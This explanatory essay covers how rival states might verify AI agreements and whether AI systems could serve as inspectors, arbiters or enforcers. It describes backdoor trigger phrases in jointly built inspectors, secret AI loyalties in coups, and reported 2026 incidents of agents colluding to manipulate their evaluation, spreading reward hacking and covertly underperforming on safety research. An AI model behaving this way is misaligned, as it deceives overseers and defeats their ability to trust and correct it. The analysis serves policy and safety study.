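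*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. It argues that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying AI would become comparable to those nuclear negotiators have managed before. Governments would need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. They would also need an incomplete system already in operation, so that they could close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. Daley also favours early joint testing, but notes that scientists took two decades to prepare verification for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

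Proposals for AI differ in how much they would restrict. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous advances by restricting the scale of training and some kinds of research, while letting people keep using today's AI. Daley's reference case sets no cap, but each side would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. A jointly governed body would compare narrow records of chip use with inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong.

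*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by Chinese and Western researchers, is the most recent proposal. The researchers start by turning broad goals into concrete claims and discuss three complementary ways of checking them: oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They also want the two countries to develop verification tools in a way both can trust. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding ones both governments would accept will take more research, testing and talks with officials and industry. In their view, more capable AI may later require more ambitious arrangements.

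Checks have at least some public support in China. Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for them in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that no Chinese body yet has clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced AI, so American experts lack an obvious counterpart. It predicts that a process lasting at least one to two years will produce several overlapping arrangements rather than one arms-control treaty.

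### Six hidden months

In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that their time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours. If both countries froze development at that level and one secretly continued at the old pace, its models' time horizons would double in about 3.6 months.

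| Time before discovery | Cheater's advantage | Cheater's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 272 hours |

If inspectors had a 20% chance of discovering the programme each month, it would still have a 26% chance of going undetected for six months. They would need a 39% chance each month to be 95% sure of discovering it in that time.

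These figures probably overstate what a hidden programme could do, because METR's trend comes from a whole industry, and a cheater with a tenth of its chips and researchers would progress more slowly. A time horizon three times as long also does not mean a threefold military advantage. But the complying side would not know how far the cheater had got, and the cheater would keep the model after being caught.

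Governments can check samples of the work done on declared chips, and perhaps one day fit those chips with flexHEGs that block forbidden runs. An agreement might therefore remove the option to cheat with declared chips. Neither method works on undeclared chips, including smuggled ones, so governments can only deter cheating with those by looking for hidden sites and threatening a response.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by the access they need. Some, such as satellite images, need little or no help from the suspected country, while others need its permission or special rules for hardware. The first kind avoids the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, but how much it can detect is uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* relies on a single analysis for its claim that a state could detect a hidden site with the power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It acknowledges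 that nobody has established the smallest detectable site and that researchers have paid too little attention to active concealment. It also acknowledges that it leaves open what should happen after a site is discovered.

A site with 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in nine or ten months if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed. To search for such sites on the ground, inspectors would have to enter military bases and intelligence buildings, where states keep other secrets. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, and Coe and Vaynman think Iran would probably not have accepted more.

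### Promises without checks

Governments and companies have so far agreed only to much weaker measures. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that the next exchange in their dialogue on risks and benefits was due by November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that the two met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting.

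Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement would be very hard to verify, because a rival can't see whether an officer considered a decision or just pressed a button.

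The White House accord of 29 September is between the US government and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) describes it as a single page that calls for "robust internal controls" and outside auditors but states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for the controls due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines at least make a failure visible, but the companies will hire the auditors before the standards exist. Congressman Ro Khanna wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead of to the companies' leaders.

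A company can also make a promise on its own and later withdraw it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics cited the decision against it in November, as The Next Web reported. Such a promise does not depend on what rivals do, and the company can cancel it with little consequence beyond some embarrassment.

### Agreements that wait for others

A conditional commitment avoids the risk of stopping alone, because it takes effect only when enough others have made matching ones. Several American states have passed such laws, promising their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote once states with a majority of electors have joined. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more flexible version for climate policy, in which each country would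 pass a law stating how much it will do, depending on what the others do.

In their example, country A offers to cut 1 gigatonne of carbon for every 2 cut worldwide, up to 10 a year. B, C and D each offer to cut 8 if the world total reaches 30. The calculation starts with the largest offers, which add up to 34. That meets every condition, so all four laws bind at once, without a treaty. If D never passes its law, the offers add up to only 26, so B and C owe nothing. A promised only half of the total, so it owes nothing either.

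All four laws would also be satisfied if nobody did anything. The mechanism rules this out by always choosing the largest set of actions that fits the conditions, which also resolves the ambiguity when two players merely promise to copy each other. A country can safely go first because its law requires nothing until the conditions are met. Countries can also make their offers rise gradually with the total, so that a recession in one country reduces everyone's obligations a little instead of cancelling them.

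In an AI agreement, countries could promise to limit training once countries with a large enough share of the world's computing power had done the same. The threshold would determine who could block the agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States had 60% of the world's advanced chips, China 25% and everyone else 15%. With a threshold of 80%, the limits would take effect once the United States and China had both joined, even if no one else did. With a threshold of 90%, the other countries could block the limits if they all refused to join.

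In theory, rational countries that can talk beforehand should reach an efficient outcome at once. In simulations of a simple climate game, learning programs did better with the mechanism than without negotiations but fell short of the theoretical result, and tests in a more detailed climate model were inconclusive. Heitzig and colleagues also assumed that every country complied. They say countries might in practice need monitoring and sanctions, as under any treaty, although courts could enforce the laws in some countries. A parliament could also repeal its law. In the AI version, a country could meet the condition with its declared chips while continuing to train on undeclared ones.

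## Proposals to let AI systems keep agreements

In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, some level of monitoring would always support a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. Human inspectors can't meet that condition, because they remember what else they saw. Baker and colleagues point out that an AI inspector's operators can wipe its memory of confidential information, so it might meet the condition. Other proposals go further and let AI systems settle disputes or stop violations themselves.

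| Role | What the AI sees | What it decides | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | One party's secrets | Whether that party has kept a rule | Nothing by itself |
| Arbiter | The contract and both sides' evidence | Who broke it and what they owe | Payment of money held in escrow |
| Policing AI | Other agents' actions | Whether an action is harmful | The action, or the gain from it |
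| Designed economy | Agents' bids and trades | Who gets which resources | Trades that break the market's rules |

### Inspectors that report only a verdict

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model as a trusted third party. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data safely, but the company doesn't want anyone to see its code. The two agree on a model, a question and the permitted answers. The model reads the code and the database, but can output only YES or NO.

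This works under three conditions. The model must retain no information between inspections. Both sides must be able to check that the right model is answering the right question and that only the answer gets out. The model must be honest and capable enough to answer correctly. Shumailov and colleagues say current technology meets each condition only partly.

A single YES or NO answer reveals at most one bit of information, however much the model has read. But an inspector who can keep asking new questions can accumulate those bits, and twenty well-chosen questions are enough to identify one item in a list of a million. A treaty would therefore have to specify which questions the inspector may ask, as well as restrict the answers to YES or NO.

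Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a looser version that answers in ordinary sentences. It runs a small open model, trained to resist attempts to extract secrets, inside secure hardware. A second model checks each answer and rewrites any that reveals too much. In a test on private documents, hostile questions got the unprotected models to repeat secrets 57% to 100% of the time. The two defences cut this to about 1%, and to between 1% and 5% for questions that asked for the secrets indirectly. An answer took about 11 seconds, or 40 if it needed rewriting, whereas one purely cryptographic method takes about five minutes per token.

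A leak rate of 1% is still too high if the inspector can try repeatedly. If attempts are independent, 100 hostile questions would extract at least one secret about 63% of the time. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Duddu and He did not consider attacks that infer secrets from the hardware's physical behaviour.

For arms control, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests having an AI screen the code, experiment logs and research documents of declared AI developers. The AI would report only relevant findings, for example that a program contains a new training algorithm. Inspectors would need to be sure that the screening happened every time, that nobody had tricked the AI and that the AI was not sabotaging the inspection.

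Even an honest AI reviewer would raise many false alarms. Suppose it reads 10,000 projects, of which ten are forbidden. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Only about 8% of the roughly 109 flagged projects would then be forbidden. The accused state can plausibly say the AI made a mistake, and the accuser has only a YES, with no evidence to show anyone else. Somebody then has to inspect the evidence, which exposes the secrets the AI was meant to protect. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests a gentler step for a similar problem in government oversight, where the accused could answer a flag by giving the AI more data.

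### An inspector both sides trust

Each rival will suspect that the other has built the inspector to favour itself. They could instead use an open model, which both can examine, and have the hardware attest that it is running unchanged. Each side could test the model by planting violations in invented records and checking whether it detects them. But Shumailov and colleagues warn that anyone with a copy of an open model can search in private for inputs that fool it. A cheater could rewrite its records until its own copy no longer flagged a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of a verification system and keeping others secret, so that a cheater can't practise against all the checks.

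The hardware raises the same suspicion. Shumailov and colleagues imagine building the model into a chip that both sides could X-ray and compare with its blueprints. They would run it inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals and cut the power to erase its memory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that doesn't require both sides to trust the same digital component. As in the sampling of training runs, the inspected state commits to its evidence before the other side picks a random part of it. That part goes into a secure environment, which gives an answer in an agreed format. Repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring protect that environment.

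Rivals would still have reason to distrust an AI inspector they built together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that a rival could hide a backdoor in a jointly developed mechanism and use it to fake compliance. In an AI inspector, the backdoor might be a phrase that makes the model answer NO whenever the code under review contains it. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it, because only the people who planted it would know the phrase. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that a mutually trusted AI for evaluating other models would be very useful, but depends on favourable technical developments.

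### Arbiters

Forethought also describes AI arbiters for commercial contracts. The AI reads the contract and confirms its interpretation with both parties before they sign up to it. If they later disagree, the AI collects documents and messages, interviews each side and explains its ruling. If the parties have put money in escrow, the AI can release it automatically. The loser can pay a small fee for a second look or a larger one for a human auditor, and can finally go to court.

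Low-cost arbitration makes the threat to pursue a small claim credible. Suppose a supplier could cheat a buyer out of $2,000 and arbitration costs $5,000. The buyer would not use it, and the supplier knows this, so a cautious buyer never places the order. If arbitration costs $20, the buyer would use it, so the order can go ahead.

Forethought concedes that AI systems can't yet handle conflicting evidence about real-world events, and that nobody can yet verify their neutrality well enough for high-stakes disputes. Most disputes between military rivals involve both conflicting evidence and high stakes. A state can also ignore any ruling on something it hasn't put in escrow.

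### Policing AIs and designed economies

A policing AI would act on other agents directly. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) tested a mild form of this in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*. A planning program observed other agents learning to play simple games and gave them rewards and punishments, which it chose by predicting how they would change what the agents learned. Agents that would otherwise have learned to defect learned to cooperate. In some games, they kept cooperating after the researchers switched the planner off. In other games, the planner had to keep intervening, though less and less.

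That planner changed the payoffs but left every move available. To stop a missile programme, an AI would need control over the factory's machines or electricity, or over an army. Rivals would have to give it that control before any dispute arose, and they would have good reason to hesitate.

A less intrusive approach, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests, is to design AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. If these systems did most of the work in a weapons laboratory, they would refuse to help a government cheat. Scher adds that closely monitoring AI workers raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. But the government could secretly train an obedient model, so its rivals would still need to find hidden computers.

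*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes designing the whole market in which AI agents deal with each other. Suppose two people's assistants are trying to book the same holiday flat for the same date. They bid in a special currency, and the one that gives way receives a payment it can spend on something its user cares about more. The market's designers could also limit how easily this currency converts into ordinary money, to keep a crash among the agents from spreading to the wider economy. They would set such limits in advance, because agents act too fast for people to supervise each decision. The paper cites the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that automated trading is thought to have set off.

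Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that no single company or government can seal such a market off from the ordinary economy. Each business may gain by connecting its own agents to that economy, so keeping the two separate is itself a collective action problem. They also cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals, so a market with fair rules could still favour people who can afford the best agents.

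### Institutions that don't drift

The most ambitious argument for AI keepers is that they could make agreements last. Human officials retire, take bribes and reinterpret their instructions. An AI keeper would work continuously and be cheap to copy, and rivals could test it in thousands of simulated crises before giving it any authority.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a human can, would make it feasible to preserve an institution's goals for millions of years or longer. One reason is that errors in digital storage can be corrected by comparing copies. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its software, and each bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in a year. If the institution compares the copies annually and resets any bit that differs from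 the other two, it gets a given bit wrong only when two copies of that bit flip in the same year, which has a chance of about three in a trillion.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how people could build an institution that enforces a constitution. They would write the constitution, align an AGI to understand the text and aim to enforce it, and give the AGI the power to do so. The result would be "lock-in", a state of affairs that nobody can later change.

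A keeper that could enforce a treaty against every government would be close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006) allows that it could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. A singleton could end arms races because no rival could challenge it. The argument for lasting institutions also relies on something like a singleton, because a strong enough outsider could destroy the keeper. It also assumes that someone has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the intended goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman show at most that such stability is feasible, not that it is desirable.

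### Whoever directs the keeper

Finnveden also wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. The paper explains how a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do their jobs would remove that check. The paper describes three dangers: AI that is openly loyal to a leader, AI with a secret loyalty, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

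Secret loyalty is especially dangerous in an AI treaty keeper, because the parties would give it authority believing it was neutral. A few people inside the company that trained the AI might be able to plant the loyalty, and the AI could pass it on if it helped to build its successors. An AI is attractive as a keeper because it never tires, can't be shamed and carries out its instructions, but these qualities would be just as useful to a usurper.

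The incentive to capture the keeper also grows with its responsibilities. Whoever captures an AI that arbitrates one contract gains at most the value of that contract, whereas capturing one that enforces every major treaty would give them power over all the signatories. *The Enlightened Absolutists* draws on the history of political thought to argue that constitutions work by deterring abuses of power, starting with dividing that power. This is hard to reconcile with a keeper that nobody can overrule. Forethought adds that even tools for confidential cooperation could help companies collude or plotters organise a coup.

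### Current models as keepers

Events in 2026 give little reason to trust current models with such authority. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an incident in July in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated during security tests, found a way to communicate and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluation. In November, Sumer Vaid reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* that 94% of agents that seldom cheated when alone did cheat after seeing a teammate get away with it. The same month, OpenAI disclosed in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without admitting it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this.

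These agents were not inspecting a treaty, but their failures are directly relevant to that job. A team of AI inspectors could pick up a bad habit from one member, and an inspector that disapproved of an agreement could quietly do its work badly. Current models could still be useful for a first reading of large amounts of code, if people check samples of what the models pass as well as what they flag.

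### Rules that outlive their reasons

A perfectly reliable keeper of agreements would create a different problem, because it would also keep harmful ones. In *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Oren Perez compares two ways for a mayor to slow traffic. A successor can easily repeal a lower speed limit but has to dig up a speed bump. Code that nobody can alter binds successors even more tightly. Perez sees its appeal for problems such as climate change, where people may refuse to make sacrifices if they expect the next generation to abandon the effort. But such devices can also preserve bad policies and undemocratic institutions, and they bind people who had no say. Courts, parliaments and civil disobedience are all less effective against self-executing code. Perez wants stricter deliberation before anyone adopts such a device, and a way to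 release people from it afterwards.

In a simple model, an unbreakable rule is better than one with an override over short periods but worse over long ones. Suppose a rule has a 0.5% chance each year of becoming harmful, after which it does 1 unit of harm a year until someone repeals it. If nobody can repeal it, the expected harm over *T* years is about 0.0025*T*². Suppose instead that an override lets people repeal a harmful rule at once, but gives a defector a 0.1% chance each year of misusing it to do 50 units of harm. The expected harm is then 0.05*T*. The two are equal at 20 years. The expected harm over ten years is 0.25 without the override and 0.5 with it, and over forty years it is 4 without the override and 2 with it.

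The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds more generally, because mistakes accumulate while the yearly risk of a breach stays the same. The break-even point depends heavily on the damage from a breach, and there may not be one. If a breach would do 5,000 in damage, the override would lead to an average of 5 in damage a year. Even a harmful rule does only 1 in damage a year, so the unbreakable rule would be better however long it lasted. The case for lock-in is therefore strongest where one violation could be catastrophic, as its supporters fear with advanced AI.

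Preventing lock-in may require a powerful authority. The economist Robin Hanson notes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and to limit competition between values. Such a power could presumably also make its own values permanent. Rodriguez and Cox introduce Daniel Kokotajlo's plan for slowing AI development, which tries to avoid that risk by spreading power widely and keeping every step reversible.

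### What each safeguard gives back

A defector can also use any mechanism that lets parties escape a bad rule, so a safeguard of this kind is worth including only if its benefit outweighs the added risk of defection.

**Expiry dates** limit how long a mistake can last. In the model above, a rule that nobody could change for ten years, but that people reviewed at each renewal, would lead to a loss of about 1 over forty years. This is less than under either alternative, but only if renewals are safe. With three renewals, the advantage over a permanent override disappears once a defector has more than about a 0.7% chance of exploiting each one. A defector who knows the expiry date can stockpile chips, staff and designs that the rule allows, and be ready to use them when it expires. The other side may then start preparing too, much as cooperation breaks down when players know which round is the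 last.

**Rival enforcers** prevent a single builder from controlling the AI that enforces an agreement. For example, each side might supply an AI that detects 80% of forbidden training runs and wrongly objects to 2% of permitted ones, with the two AIs making mistakes independently.

| Rule for stopping a run | Forbidden runs stopped | Lawful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One AI decides | 80% | 2% |
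| Either AI can stop it | 96% | 4% |
| Both must agree to stop it | 64% | 0.04% |

If both AIs must agree to stop a run, a state that has rigged its own AI can carry out any forbidden run. If either AI can stop a run, that state can't escape the rule, but it can halt its rival's work, as it could with a guarantee processor of its own. The draft treaty in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) applies the second rule to human inspectors, requiring both the American and the Chinese inspectors on site to approve a large training run. That seems right where a missed violation is much worse than a delay. But the figure of 96% would be too high if both AIs shared the same blind spots. Törnberg warns that apparently independent agents often share models and training data, and recommends drawing scientific reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families.

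**Human override** allows people to correct an AI keeper that has misread the rules or turned against them. If the override lets them give the keeper orders, it is a power that someone plotting a coup would want. Even the power to halt the keeper is enough for a defector, who needs it out of action only until the forbidden work is done. The defector could bribe or threaten the people who hold that power, or fake an emergency. Requiring approval from several states makes this harder but also slows the response to a real malfunction. The people in charge may also depend on the keeper for most of what they know.

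**Narrow mandates** reduce what anyone gains by taking control of the AI that keeps an agreement, but leave a defector free to work outside them. MIRI's draft would move clusters with the power of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into monitored facilities. But according to a study Scher cites, developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight such chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. An AI that watched only the monitored facilities would miss such research. The narrowest mandate, to report a verdict and stop nothing, gives the least power to anyone who takes control of the AI, but it doesn't prevent defection. Other governments must then decide whether to believe the verdict and what to do about it.
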